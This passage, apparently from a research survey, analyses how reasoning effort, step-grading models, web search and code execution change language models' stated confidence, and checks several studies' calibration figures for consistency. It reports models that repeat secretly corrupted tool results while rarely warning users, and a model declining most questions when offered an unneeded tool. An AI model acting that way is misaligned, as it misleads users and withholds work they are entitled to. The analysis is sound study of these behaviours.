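Yoon and colleagues tested which part of the reasoning mattered by having GPT-4.1 edit R1-Distill-Qwen's chains. R1-Distill-Qwen then received each edited chain and gave an answer and a confidence level. None of the edits changed accuracy by more than one percentage point, although removing the entire chain lowered it by about three points.

| Reasoning chain | ECE, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | ECE, NonambigQA | AUROC, NonambigQA |
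|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| Without the final passage on confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| Without phrases such as "I think" | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| No chain | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

Removing alternatives and backtracking from the reasoning chain worsened results the most. Removing the passage in which the model assessed its own confidence made little difference. Without its hedging phrases, the model became overconfident, but its stated confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones. On TriviaQA, it stated a confidence of either 95% or 65% for almost every answer, and the answers at 95% were mostly right.

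The edit that removed backtracking also removed any text that didn't support the final answer. In one example, the question is which country's highest order is the Order of the Elephant. In the original chain, the model settles on Denmark after considering Britain, Canada, Sweden and Norway and admitting several times that it isn't sure. The edited chain mentions only Denmark. Models were more confident after reading these one-sided arguments, as one would expect. The experiment shows that stated confidence responds to doubts in the chain, but it doesn't show that adding more doubts would improve calibration. When Yoon and colleagues made the models continue by adding "Wait" to the end of a finished chain, calibration did not reliably improve.

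Ordinary models can get some of the same benefit without special training. When given three examples of R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning, three chat models had lower ECE and higher AUROC on both sets of factual questions. The largest change was in GLM-4's ECE on NonambigQA, which fell from 0.338 to 0.126.

### More reasoning effort in the same model

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini at low, medium and high reasoning effort. The models answered questions from five sets and stated their confidence as a number from 0 to 100. The main results are averages over the two models.

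On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and reduced ECE by 5.5%. If both figures are percentage points and all the miscalibration was overconfidence, mean confidence rose by about 5.3 points, roughly half as much as accuracy. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that GPT-4 had each answered wrongly at least once, extra effort barely improved accuracy, and ECE rose by much more than accuracy did. On easier sets, neither accuracy nor ECE changed much.

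On average over the five sets, more effort improved both accuracy and calibration. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's abstract, which concludes that reasoning models "become even more overconfident with deeper reasoning". That conclusion rests partly on questions that the models got wrong at every level of effort. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so ECE equals the mean confidence. Between low and high effort, it rose by 7 points for o3-mini and by 2 for Claude.

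A model can become more confident in its mistakes, which makes them harder to catch, without becoming less calibrated. Suppose a model gives every answer the same confidence, and more reasoning raises both its accuracy and its confidence from 64% to 80%. Its ECE is 0 before and after, but it is now 16 points more confident in the answers it still gets wrong.

### Guessing how confident experts are

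*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) varied reasoning over a much wider range, giving Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash budgets of between 0 and 24,576 tokens. In one task, the model saw 300 statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) with their confidence labels removed, and had to guess whether each had been labelled low, medium, high or very high confidence. A second task used the five categories into which the International Agency for Research on Cancer sorts substances and exposures according to the evidence that they cause cancer.

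The researchers converted the climate labels to numbers from 0 to 3 and compared the average guess with the average true label. The model overestimated the experts' confidence by 6% without reasoning and by 21.3% with a reasoning budget of 384 tokens. On the cancer task, the overestimate grew from 15.6% to 35.6% at 320 tokens. Both increases came within the first 2% of the maximum budget.

This test measures how accurately the model guesses the IPCC's labels rather than calibration as defined here, because the model never states how likely its own answer is to be right. It could guess "very high" while being quite unsure that this is the IPCC's label. An overestimate in this test is therefore an error in the answer. A little reasoning pushed the guesses upward, but the results don't show whether the model became too sure of them.

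Accuracy in guessing the climate labels also did not rise steadily with the reasoning budget. It was 41.7% without reasoning, reached 45.0% with 64 to 192 tokens, dropped to 35.7% at 768 and returned to 41.7% at the maximum. The early gain was ten statements out of 300 and could be due to chance.

Lacombe and colleagues also let the models search the web, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on the climate labels rose from 48.7% to 89.3%. They conclude that access to information matters more than depth of reasoning. This result also concerns accuracy, not calibration. The gain may have come from searches that found the labels themselves, because the statements came from published reports that print the label in parentheses directly after each statement.

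### A small model and trap questions

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, offer a theory of how reasoning could make a model overconfident. They suppose that a model settles on an answer in its first few words and then writes text that fits it. If that answer is wrong, more reasoning adds apparent support without correcting the error, so confidence rises but accuracy doesn't. They derive this by assuming that the first answer stays fixed, and they acknowledge that real models sometimes change their answers midway.

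To test the theory, the researchers wrote 47 questions with tempting wrong answers, such as a puzzle about a frog that climbs a wall by day and slips back at night. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, answered them under four instructions, ranging from no reasoning to several approaches with checks. They ran each condition three times. They also tested the larger Llama-3.3-70B, but only without reasoning. Across both models, only 42% of the replies were usable.

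The table gives the results for the small model. Mean confidence is the sum of the reported accuracy and signed gap.

| Instruction | Accuracy | Signed gap | Mean confidence | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0.461 | 0.493 | 0.954 | 0.044 |
| Reason in two or three sentences | 0.732 | 0.249 | 0.981 | 0.104 |
| Work step by step | 0.653 | 0.336 | 0.989 | 0.050 |
| Try several approaches and check | 0.739 | 0.245 | 0.984 | 0.015 |

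Hiremath and Hiremath base their main claim on the ECE column, in which brief reasoning looks worst, but those values can't be right. Errors in opposite directions cancel in the signed gap but not in ECE, so ECE can't be smaller than the size of the gap. With a gap of 0.493, the ECE on the same answers must be at least 0.493, not 0.044.

The model was less overconfident with any amount of reasoning than with none, as measured by the signed gap. Its confidence stayed close to 100%, so nearly all the change in the gap came from accuracy. The theory may still describe some individual errors. For example, the model gave the same wrong answer to one logic question with complete confidence both without reasoning and with brief reasoning. But the experiment provides no good evidence that reasoning increased overconfidence overall.

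### Why the results seem to conflict

Much of the disagreement is only apparent. Lacombe and colleagues measured something other than the model's confidence in its own answers, and the signed gaps from the trap questions favor reasoning. However, Yoon and colleagues found that reasoning improved calibration even on factual questions, while Mei and colleagues found that more reasoning effort worsened it on SimpleQA.

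The results may differ because the two teams made different comparisons. Yoon and colleagues mostly compared a reasoning model with a separately trained chat model, so training could account for some of the difference. It cannot account for all of it, because Qwen3 improved when the same model switched from answering directly to reasoning, and chat models improved after seeing examples of reasoning. The starting point of each comparison may matter more. Mei and colleagues had no condition without reasoning, so they measured the effect of extending an existing chain. If most of the benefit comes early, both results can be true, and the failure of "Wait" to improve calibration fits this account.

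The type of question also matters. Calibration improved on GPQA and worsened on SimpleQA, perhaps because further reasoning can help a model derive the answer to a science problem but can't supply a name or date it can't recall. It may instead produce arguments for a guess. Recall can't be the full explanation, though, because the reasoning models were better calibrated on TriviaQA and NonambigQA, which also test recall.

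SimpleQA is harder than TriviaQA and NonambigQA, and the two studies also used different formats for stated confidence. The reasoning models that Mei and colleagues tested got less than 40% of SimpleQA right, while most of those in the other study scored above 70% on TriviaQA and around 50% on NonambigQA. Mei and colleagues asked for plain numbers. When the other study used plain numbers, the advantage in ECE mostly disappeared on NonambigQA, the harder of its two factual sets. The results of the two studies are therefore close under their most similar conditions, with reasoning doing little or nothing to improve ECE on hard factual questions when confidence is given as a number.

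Model size explains less about when reasoning harms calibration. The one experiment on small models doesn't show such harm, and the decline on SimpleQA occurred in two leading commercial models of early 2025. One might have expected harm in small models because Yoon and colleagues found that the calibration advantage of reasoning models grew with size.

The experiments suggest that some reasoning improves a model's stated confidence compared with none, especially for ranking its answers by how likely they are to be correct. Further reasoning improves calibration mainly when it also makes the answers more accurate. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since changed how models reason and how much, so these effects may be larger or smaller in current systems.

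### Stopping a chain early

All these comparisons use the confidence a model states at the end. Researchers can also measure how confidence changes during reasoning by forcing the model to answer early. They cut off a finished chain partway, add a marker that closes the reasoning, followed by "Answer:", and let the model continue. Yoon and colleagues did this at every tenth of the chain, from 0% to 100%. The 0% and 100% points give confidence before and after reasoning, a pair that some training experiments also use.

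In one of their examples, the question is which Athenian reformer set up the council of 500. R1-Distill-Qwen gave the correct answer, Cleisthenes, at every point in the chain, but its confidence changed. Confidence rose after a step that credited Cleisthenes with creating the council, fell when Pericles came up as an alternative, and rose again after Pericles was ruled out.

Across the factual questions, the reasoning models' Brier scores and AUROC improved steadily as the chain progressed, while accuracy stayed fairly stable. ECE also improved, except in Qwen3, where the trend was unclear. The ordinary models showed no consistent improvement, and those tested on NonambigQA had their best Brier scores before any reasoning. Because this method uses the same questions throughout the chain, differences in the mix of questions can't explain the changes. However, a forced answer shows only the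 answer the model would give if interrupted at that point. The model might not have settled on an answer if it had been free to continue.

Mei and colleagues also had a fresh copy of the model read a finished chain and rate its answer. A neutral request for a rating slightly increased ECE on average. Asking the copy to look for flaws reduced ECE for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, particularly on SimpleQA, but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident. Asking for flaws may lower confidence in every answer, which would reduce an overconfident model's ECE even if the copy found no real mistakes. A ranking measure such as AUROC could help show whether the copy had found real mistakes, but they report only calibration errors.

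### Sampling several continuations

A third method applies self-consistency to a partial solution: the model finishes it several times from a chosen point in the chain.

Zhao (2026), in *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, used this method with Qwen2.5-7B on 300 school arithmetic problems from a set called GSM8K. After each step, the model completed the solution five times, and Zhao calculated the entropy of the answers:

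H = −Σ pₐ × ln(pₐ)

Here pₐ is the share of the five completions that give answer a. If all five agree, the entropy is 0. A split of three to two gives 0.67, and five different answers give 1.61. Falling entropy means the completions are converging on one answer.

In 221 of the 300 chains, entropy never rose from one step to the next, and 68.8% of these chains ended in the right answer, compared with 46.8% of the rest. The total fall in entropy was almost unrelated to correctness, since a chain can converge quickly on a wrong answer. On 500 harder mathematics problems, accuracy was 63.7% for chains with no rises in entropy, 43.4% with one, 24.2% with two and 9.7% with three or more.

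Some of this difference could reflect difficulty, because harder problems tend to have longer chains, which have more chances for a rise. In the 300-problem sample, however, correcting for chain length only lowered the correlation with correctness from 0.20 to 0.18. The method is no better than ordinary self-consistency. When each was used to pick the most reliable 74% of answers, self-consistency, measured as agreement among three complete solutions, gave 70.6% accuracy, and the entropy method gave 68.8%. Both did better than the model's own stated confidence, which was practically unrelated to correctness.

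### Token probabilities at each step

Zhao also measured calibration at each step, using token probabilities. The reported ECE rose from 0.195 at the first step to 0.357 at the eighth, but the measurement doesn't support the conclusion that confidence becomes less reliable as reasoning goes on.

The confidence at each step is scored against the final answer because nobody had labeled the individual steps as right or wrong. If a model writes a correct second step with high probability and makes its only mistake in the sixth, the second step still counts as overconfident. The test therefore measures how well token probabilities predict a correct final answer. Even with correct labels for each step, calibrated step confidences would not automatically give a calibrated confidence in the whole answer.

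The set of problems also changes from step to step. All 300 chains had a first step, but only 25 had an eighth in the analysis that gives these ECE values (the paper also gives a count of 42). The problems that needed eight steps were probably harder. The confidence barely changed. Zhao converted the average log-probability of each step's tokens to a confidence with a formula that can't give a value above 0.818, and at the first step every chain's confidence was between 0.802 and 0.818.

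When confidence is nearly constant, ECE is roughly the difference between that constant and accuracy. At the first step, accuracy was 63%, which gives an ECE of about 0.19. At the eighth step, ECE was 0.312 with bins of equal width, which implies that roughly half of the remaining problems ended in a correct answer. The higher figure of 0.357 comes from splitting the 25 problems into ten bins with equal numbers of problems, where chance alone adds a good deal of error.

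The rise in ECE thus mostly reflects which problems have long chains. Showing that calibration itself gets worse would require following the same problems from the first step to the last, as experiments with forced early answers do. The direction of the error also depends on the sample. In a later run on all 1,319 problems, the same model got about 90% right, so a fixed confidence of 0.81 would have been too low.

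### Models that grade steps

The confidence estimate can also come from a second model. A process reward model is trained to grade the steps of a solution, and other programs use its scores to decide which partial solutions to continue. Researchers often interpret the score, which ranges from 0 to 1, as the probability that continuing from a given step will lead to the right answer.

In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) tested that interpretation. They collected partial solutions from six open language models, had each model continue many times from the same point, and counted how often it reached the right answer. This gave them an estimate of each partial solution's true success rate, which can be anywhere between 0 and 1, whereas a finished answer is either right or wrong. They could then compare each score with that estimate.

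The scores were usually too high. For Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, one of the best small open graders at the time, ECE ranged from 0.098 to 0.279 on the competition-style problems in MATH500, depending on which model was solving them. On the harder AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, it ranged from 0.236 to 0.508. One reason is that the grader's input includes the partial solution but not which model will finish it. It therefore gives the same score to a strong model that may succeed from that point and a weak one that usually fails.

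Standard recalibration applies one rule to all scores, so it can't use the content of the problem to separate easy cases from hard ones. It helped with some weak models but generally failed on AIME. Park and colleagues instead retrained the grader's output layer on sampled continuations from 500 training problems. The new layer predicts several quantiles of the success rate, such as the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles, instead of a single score. For a quantile β, a predicted rate r and an observed rate p, the training penalty is:

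β × max(0, p − r) + (1 − β) × max(0, r − p)

At β = 0.1, the loss for an overestimate is nine times the loss for an underestimate of the same size. This lowers the prediction to a cautious value that the true rate should exceed about 90% of the time. The 50% quantile, or median, is the ordinary estimate.

With the median, ECE for partial solutions by R1-Qwen-7B fell from 0.508 to 0.069 on AIME, but only from 0.110 to 0.086 on MATH500. The AIME result is less impressive than it looks because success there was rare. R1-Qwen-7B solved 14% of the problems in a single attempt, and the weakest model solved 0.4%. A grader that gave every partial solution a very low score would also have a small ECE. The corrected grader may have come close to scoring this way, since its cautious estimates called for more than 90% of the maximum number of attempts on AIME, whichever model was solving the problems.

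The correction has a clear practical use in deciding how many times a model should attempt a problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have at least one success with probability C, a system needs about:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

A 99% chance of at least one success takes 7 attempts if p is 0.5 and 44 if p is 0.1. If a grader reports 0.5 when the true rate is 0.1, the system would stop after 7 attempts, which have only a 52% chance of including a right answer. The formula gives the best case, because the system must also pick the right answer out of the attempts.

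Park and colleagues applied this rule with a limit of 64 attempts. The original scores were so optimistic that the system almost always stopped after one attempt, so its accuracy was no better than with a single attempt. With the corrected scores, R1-Qwen-7B reached 85.7% accuracy on MATH500 using 31% of the attempts, compared with 86.4% using all 64 and 75.6% using one.

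## Experiments that turn web search or code execution on and off

A tool can supply information a model lacks or do a calculation the model would get wrong, so its effect on confidence may be quite different from that of longer reasoning, which relies on what the model already knows. The cleanest way to measure a tool's effect is to give one model the same questions with and without the tool. Comparisons between different products can't isolate this effect, because their models and instructions also differ.

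Few studies of this kind ask the model for its confidence. Of those that do, two conclude that web search makes models overconfident, and one also concludes that running code has the opposite effect. The published numbers don't fully support either conclusion.

### Web search in four commercial models

The August 2026 version of *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) tested the search tools built into four commercial models: GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini from OpenAI, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic. The models answered 783 questions about facts tied to dates before their training ended, such as who was president of Mozambique in 1996, so in principle they could answer from memory.

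Each model answered every question with search off and with search on. With search on, it could search up to twice, but searching was optional and not encouraged in the prompt. In both conditions, the model was instructed to give a short answer and a confidence between 0 and 1 in the same reply. Answers counted as correct if they exactly matched one of the accepted variants.

In the table, arrows run from search off to search on. The last column gives the share of answers that were wrong with search.

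| Model | Accuracy (%) | ECE | Brier score | Error rate with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 52.3 → 84.6 | 0.10 → 0.27 | 0.11 → 0.31 | 0.154 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4 → 74.7 | 0.14 → 0.26 | 0.17 → 0.33 | 0.253 |
| GPT-5 | 75.5 → 90.7 | 0.10 → 0.17 | 0.15 → 0.29 | 0.093 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1 → 86.8 | 0.08 → 0.21 | 0.16 → 0.41 | 0.132 |

Search raised accuracy by 14 to 33 points, but ECE and Brier scores got worse for all four models. Kale concludes that search inflates stated confidence and that all four models became "systematically overconfident". The paper doesn't report mean confidence or the signed gap between confidence and accuracy, either of which would test this directly. Its other figures still limit what the models' confidence could have been.

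### Did search make these models overconfident?

Overconfidence alone can't raise ECE above the error rate. GPT-5 with search had an error rate of 0.093 and a reported ECE of 0.17, so at least 0.077 of the ECE must come from answers that were right more often than the model's stated confidence implied. The other three models' ECEs also exceed their error rates, although Claude Haiku 4.5's does so by less than 0.01.

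The Brier scores are even harder to explain by overconfidence. The same limit applies, because a model that always claims certainty has a Brier score equal to its error rate, but GPT-5's score with search is about three times its error rate. All four models also scored worse than 0.25, which a model would get by stating 50% confidence in every answer.

GPT-5's score of 0.29 implies that its mean confidence was at most 0.803, about 10 points below its accuracy of 0.907. Its wrong answers can contribute at most 0.093 to the score, so its correct answers must contribute at least 0.197. Each correct answer contributes the square of the gap between its confidence and 1, and that square is never larger than the gap itself. The gaps on correct answers must therefore put mean confidence at least 0.197 below 1. The same calculation puts Claude Sonnet 4.6's mean confidence at no more than 0.722, compared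 with an accuracy of 0.868. If the figures are right, the two larger models were underconfident on average with search, which is the opposite of Kale's reading.

The accuracy, ECE and Brier score reported for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with search can't all describe the same set of answers. The Brier score is a base-rate term plus reliability minus resolution. Reliability can't exceed ECE, because it averages the squares of the same differences between confidence and accuracy, none of which is above 1. Here the base-rate term is 0.115 and ECE is about 0.21, so the Brier score should be no higher than about 0.325. Differences in confidence within a bin could add a few hundredths if Kale used the usual ten bins, but not enough to reach the reported 0.41.

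The paper's accuracy figures also conflict with its counts of individual outcomes. GPT-5 used search on 655 questions, and it got 418 of those wrong when it answered without search. Even if it got every other question right, its accuracy without search could be at most 46.6%, but the paper reports 75.5%. With search, it got 131 of the 655 wrong, so its accuracy could be at most 83.3%, but the paper reports 90.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's figures also conflict in both conditions, and GPT-5-mini's conflict in one. Only Claude Haiku 4.5's counts agree with its accuracy in both conditions, and even its Brier score is possible only if it had low confidence in some correct answers.

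Kale does not name the bins or say whether the calibration figures cover all 783 questions. If they cover only questions on which the model searched, GPT-5's error rate rises to 20%. An ECE of 0.17 would then be possible, but overconfidence alone could not produce a Brier score of 0.29. Another possible explanation is that replies with no readable confidence counted as 0%, which would make many correct answers look underconfident. The evaluation protocol gives no rule for such replies. The models could not have given their confidence before searching, because the protocol's prompt asks for the answer and the confidence together.

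The table therefore doesn't show whether the higher ECE comes from overconfidence, underconfidence or a mistake in the calculation. Kale tested two wordings of the confidence request on 100 questions with two models, and found correlations of 0.84 to 0.88 between the two versions. This shows only that the models ranked the answers similarly under both wordings, which could still produce confidence that is too high or too low.

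The study has a second set of 288 questions whose answers changed after the models' training, such as who currently holds an office. Because these questions require search, they would be a better test of whether models trust search results too much, but Kale did not ask for confidence on them. Accuracy ranged from 60.8% to 71.4%. The models skipped the search on 6% to 13% of these questions and got every one of those wrong.

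The number of times a model searches may indicate how reliable its answer is. On the 783 dated questions, GPT-5 was right 92.4% of the time when it chose not to search, 85.2% after one search and 71.2% after two. The model probably searched more on questions it found hard, so the drop doesn't show that searching made its answers worse. A well-calibrated model should state lower confidence after two searches than after none, and breaking down stated confidence by number of searches would show whether these models did.

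### Search and code in a small model

*The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evidence tools from verification tools. Evidence tools, such as web search and document retrieval, bring in outside information that may be irrelevant or wrong. Verification tools, such as code interpreters and calculators, carry out precise instructions and return a definite result or an error message.

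The experiments tested one tool of each kind, search and code execution, with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open model with 3 billion parameters. For search, the model answered factual questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. For code, it solved competition problems from AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500. The model was tested under three conditions for each tool: without the tool, with a prompt that let it call the tool, and after reinforcement learning had trained it to use the tool.

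The measure is the model's mean stated confidence in each condition on the questions it got wrong in all three. If there were three such questions and the model stated 80%, 90% and 100% confidence in its answers in one condition, the mean for that condition would be 0.90. Because the questions are the same in every condition, a change in the mix of questions can't explain a difference in confidence.

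In each cell, the three numbers are for no tool, prompted tool use and trained tool use.

| Question set | Tool | Accuracy (%) | Mean confidence on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 15.5 → 34.3 → 43.1 | 0.879 → 0.901 → 0.948 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 18.7 → 22.4 → 27.4 | 0.859 → 0.911 → 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 12.2 → 4.4 → 18.2 | 0.968 → 0.915 → 0.868 |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 15.7 → 5.8 → 19.8 | 0.968 → 0.904 → 0.879 |
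| MATH-500 | Code | 63.4 → 48.6 → 77.0 | 0.971 → 0.913 → 0.890 |

On all five question sets, the model became more confident in its mistakes with web search and less confident in them with code execution. Xuan and colleagues conclude that evidence tools, such as web search, cause severe overconfidence and that verification tools, such as code execution, reduce it.

The largest changes are between the model without a tool and the model trained to use one, but training might have changed the model's confidence even without a tool. Prompting the model to search comes closer to isolating the tool's effect because the model's weights stay the same. On Natural Questions, prompting raised the model's confidence in wrong answers by 0.022, about a third of the total rise of 0.069. On HotpotQA, the rise from prompting was 0.052, about half of the total. The paper reports statistically significant differences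 between no tool and trained tool use, but not for the prompted condition.

### Confidence in errors and the overall gap

Mean confidence on wrong answers leaves out every correct answer, so it doesn't measure calibration. It can rise while calibration improves, as with longer reasoning, or fall while calibration gets worse, if a tool turns many right answers into wrong ones. Both seem to have happened in this experiment.

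The overall signed gap can be estimated by assuming that the model was as confident in all its answers as in its shared mistakes. For the trained models, this estimate is within about 0.01 of the ECE the paper reports on four of the five question sets. On MATH-500, where most answers were right, it is 0.03 too low, probably because the model was somewhat more confident in its correct answers.

| Question set | Tool | No tool | Prompted | Trained |
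|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| MATH-500 | Code | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.12 |

By this estimate, prompting the model to search narrowed the gap considerably on Natural Questions and hardly changed it on HotpotQA. Prompting it to use code widened the gap on all three mathematics sets. The differences on AIME are small, but the MATH-500 result is fairly secure. Without code, the model was wrong on 36.6% of the problems, so its gap could not have exceeded 0.366 even if it had stated full confidence every time. With code, the estimated gap is 0.43. Accuracy fell by 15 points with code, while confidence in wrong answers fell by about 6 points.

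The gap did narrow when the model was trained to use code, mainly because the trained model solved more problems. Access to a code interpreter alone therefore can't explain the improvement.

Other small models also lose accuracy when they get a tool they can't use well. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) reports a test with a calculator on GSM-Hard, a set of word problems with large numbers. With the calculator, one small Llama 3.2 model corrected 10 answers but got 219 wrong that it had previously got right. A stronger model would probably make fewer such mistakes, so code could affect the overall gap quite differently.

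### Why search and code might differ

Xuan and colleagues suggest that code execution and web search give different feedback. A program can fail visibly, with a syntax error or a crash, which signals to the model that something is wrong. A search almost always returns something, even if none of it answers the question. The model may then treat the results as support for its answer, particularly when the pages share words with the question. They also suggest that a model treats searching itself as a sign that it has done its research.

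One of Kale's examples fits this account. Asked who was chief executive of the Open Knowledge Foundation in 2016, a model searched for "OKF CEO" and answered Renata Avila, a name from the foundation's Wikipedia page. The correct answer was Pavel Richter. The search worked normally, and nothing in the results would have indicated to the model that its query had left out the year. In a sample of wrong answers to the dated questions, poor search queries caused at least half of each model's errors, while misreading good evidence caused 11% to 17%.

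The experiment with Qwen2.5-3B doesn't establish this explanation, because the subject changed along with the tool. All the search questions were factual and all the code questions were mathematical. The model's confidence in its wrong answers without a tool also differed by subject. It was already about 97% on mathematics, which left little room for an increase, but below 88% on factual questions.

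A direct test of whether visible failure is what matters would use both tools on the same questions and change only the feedback. Researchers could hide the code interpreter's error messages, or have the search engine return nothing when it finds no good match. If visible failure is what matters, hiding errors should raise confidence in wrong answers, and empty results should lower it. A simpler check would separate the existing code runs by whether a program failed. Confidence should fall mainly in the runs with an error message.

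#### Tools that fail silently

An experiment on corrupted tool results comes close to the first of these tests, but it measures models' answers, not their confidence. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) secretly changed the results that 14 models received from their tools. They replaced the right answer in search results with a plausible wrong one. In code output, they changed the numbers by between 1% and 100% and reversed the sign in half the cases. The program appeared to run normally, with no error message.

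The models repeated the false search result in 68.0% of cases and the false code output in 35.5%. Among questions they could answer correctly without a tool, the figures were 56.4% and 33.5%. Because the false code output gave no visible sign of failure, these results suggest that error messages do not fully explain why the models relied on code less than search. Arithmetic may have been easier for them to check, since they could solve 85% of those problems without a tool, compared with 55% of the search questions.

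In a further test with six models, Yang and colleagues presented the same false content as information from the user instead of as a tool result. For search, this made almost no difference. The models adopted the false answer in 75.4% of cases when it came from a search and 77.4% when it came from the user. If searching created false certainty, one would expect a lower figure for information from the user. For code, the models adopted the false answer in 40.2% of cases when it came from a program they had run, but in only 1.8% when it came from the user. Models may therefore place special trust in program output, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that code makes them more cautious. The two conditions also differed in whether the model had access to a tool, so the source of the information may not explain all of this.

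Models sometimes repeated false tool output even after mentioning a conflict in their reasoning. Two Qwen models did so in 88% to 96% of the runs where they adopted false code output, and in 50% to 59% of the runs where they adopted false search results. Across all 14 models, only 4.2% of the final answers containing false results from search or code included a warning to the user. Asking for confidence in this experiment would show whether models state lower confidence when their reasoning contains doubts.

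#### Irrelevant text

Extra text might raise a model's confidence even when the model did not search for it. *NOVA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by putting passages directly into the prompts of two 8-billion-parameter models. One condition provided a single passage containing the answer, while others added two unhelpful passages.

Average stated confidence rose when the extra passages were irrelevant, or were on topic but did not contain the answer. ECE also rose and AUROC fell, so confidence became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Passages that supported a wrong answer harmed calibration most but left average confidence about the same, probably because accuracy fell and confidence did not fall with it. These results support the idea that models treat more text as more evidence, at least in small models. They don't show the overall effect of retrieval, since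 the test always included the right passage and had no condition without passages.

An older experiment found less evidence of this effect. *Understanding the Impact of Confidence in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Ozaki, Kato and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models on multiple-choice medical questions and measured confidence from token probabilities. Giving the models three unrelated documents rarely raised their confidence. One exception was Phi-3.5, a small Microsoft model, whose average probability for its wrong answers to one question set rose from 0.51 to at least 0.80. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because the models here answered without a reasoning chain and token probabilities can behave differently from stated confidence.

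Search can also inflate token probabilities because of copying. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reports that search agents copy much of what they write from the pages they retrieve, including 82% of the tokens for one model on one question set. Copied words are easy to predict, so they tend to have high probabilities whether or not they lead to the right answer. Copying does not explain why a model would write "95%" when asked for its confidence.

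#### A better search engine

Xuan and colleagues also attribute the overconfidence to noise in search results. If they are right, better results should reduce it. Their data allow a rough check, because they ran the same search-trained 3-billion-parameter model on the same 1,000 factual questions with two search systems, one that searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and one that searched the live web through a commercial service.

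Accuracy rose from 34.8% with the old Wikipedia copy to 76.2% with web search, and ECE fell from 0.610 to about 0.21. If nearly all the miscalibration was overconfidence, mean confidence was about 96% with the Wikipedia copy and 97% with web search. The overconfidence therefore seems to come from the model failing to adjust its confidence to the quality of its sources, rather than from noise pushing its confidence upward.

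### Larger and newer models

Xuan and colleagues note that they tested only models with 3 to 7 billion parameters and that the pattern may change with size. No one seems to have directly replicated their experiments on a leading model. In the closest test, models make forecasts rather than answer factual questions, and the results for search are more favorable.

*TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) tested ten models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 150 yes-or-no questions from Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on future events. Each model forecast every question at five points between the opening and closing of betting, with and without web search. The search tool filtered out pages published after the forecast date, and the models did not see the betting prices. A forecast states a model's confidence, since a 30% probability of "yes" amounts to 70% confidence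 in "no".

The researchers compared each model's Brier score with the score of the market price at the same moment:

Brier skill score = 1 − (model's Brier score / market's Brier score)

A score of 0 means the model did as well as the market, and a negative score means it did worse. Search improved the overall scores of all ten models. Claude Opus 4.5 went from about −0.59 without search to −0.07 with it, which means its Brier score went from 59% higher than the market's to 7% higher. GPT-5.2 improved less, from 39% higher to 25% higher.

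These results show that search can make stated probabilities more accurate overall, but not whether calibration itself improved. A Brier score also improves when a model gets better at separating likely events from unlikely ones, and search may have helped with this enough to outweigh some added overconfidence. The benefit was usually largest just before a market closed, when the news could nearly settle the question. For Claude Opus 4.5, the gain in skill score was 0.19 near the opening and 1.38 near the close.

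Search also lowered scores in 6 of the 50 combinations of model and time. On political questions, 7 of the 10 models did worse with search, and GPT-5.2's score fell from −0.005, almost level with the market, to −0.484. Each subject had only 30 markets, and Lee and colleagues give no margins of error, so the differences between subjects may not appear in a larger sample.

In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested newer large models, including GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Fable 5, on 41 financial questions with tools for reading files in a folder. Accuracy fell by 4 to 18 points when the folder contained irrelevant documents as well as those with the answer. Sánchez describes the models as stating the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. All conditions included tools, so the experiment can't show how tools affected the models' confidence.

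A replication would also have to account for questions that a model stops answering when it gets a tool. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) reports that six models answered 98.2% of a set of questions correctly without tools, but only 63.5% when the prompt offered a related tool they did not need. One model declined about three-quarters of the questions, while another lost almost none. If researchers compared confidence only on the questions each model answered, the two conditions would cover different questions, and calibration could appear to change even if the model's confidence in each answer had not.

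## Tests of web-search agents and products on hard questions

Questions whose answers are very hard to find but easy to check make a good test of search agents, because a model is unlikely to answer them from memory and one simple query won't find the answer. The best-known set is OpenAI's BrowseComp, with 1,266 questions, and other teams have since written Chinese and Korean versions. In most of these tests, the agent must also state its confidence. The tests are end-to-end, meaning they score the final answer of a whole run, so the model, its search engine and its instructions all affect the result.

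### Questions built backwards from answers

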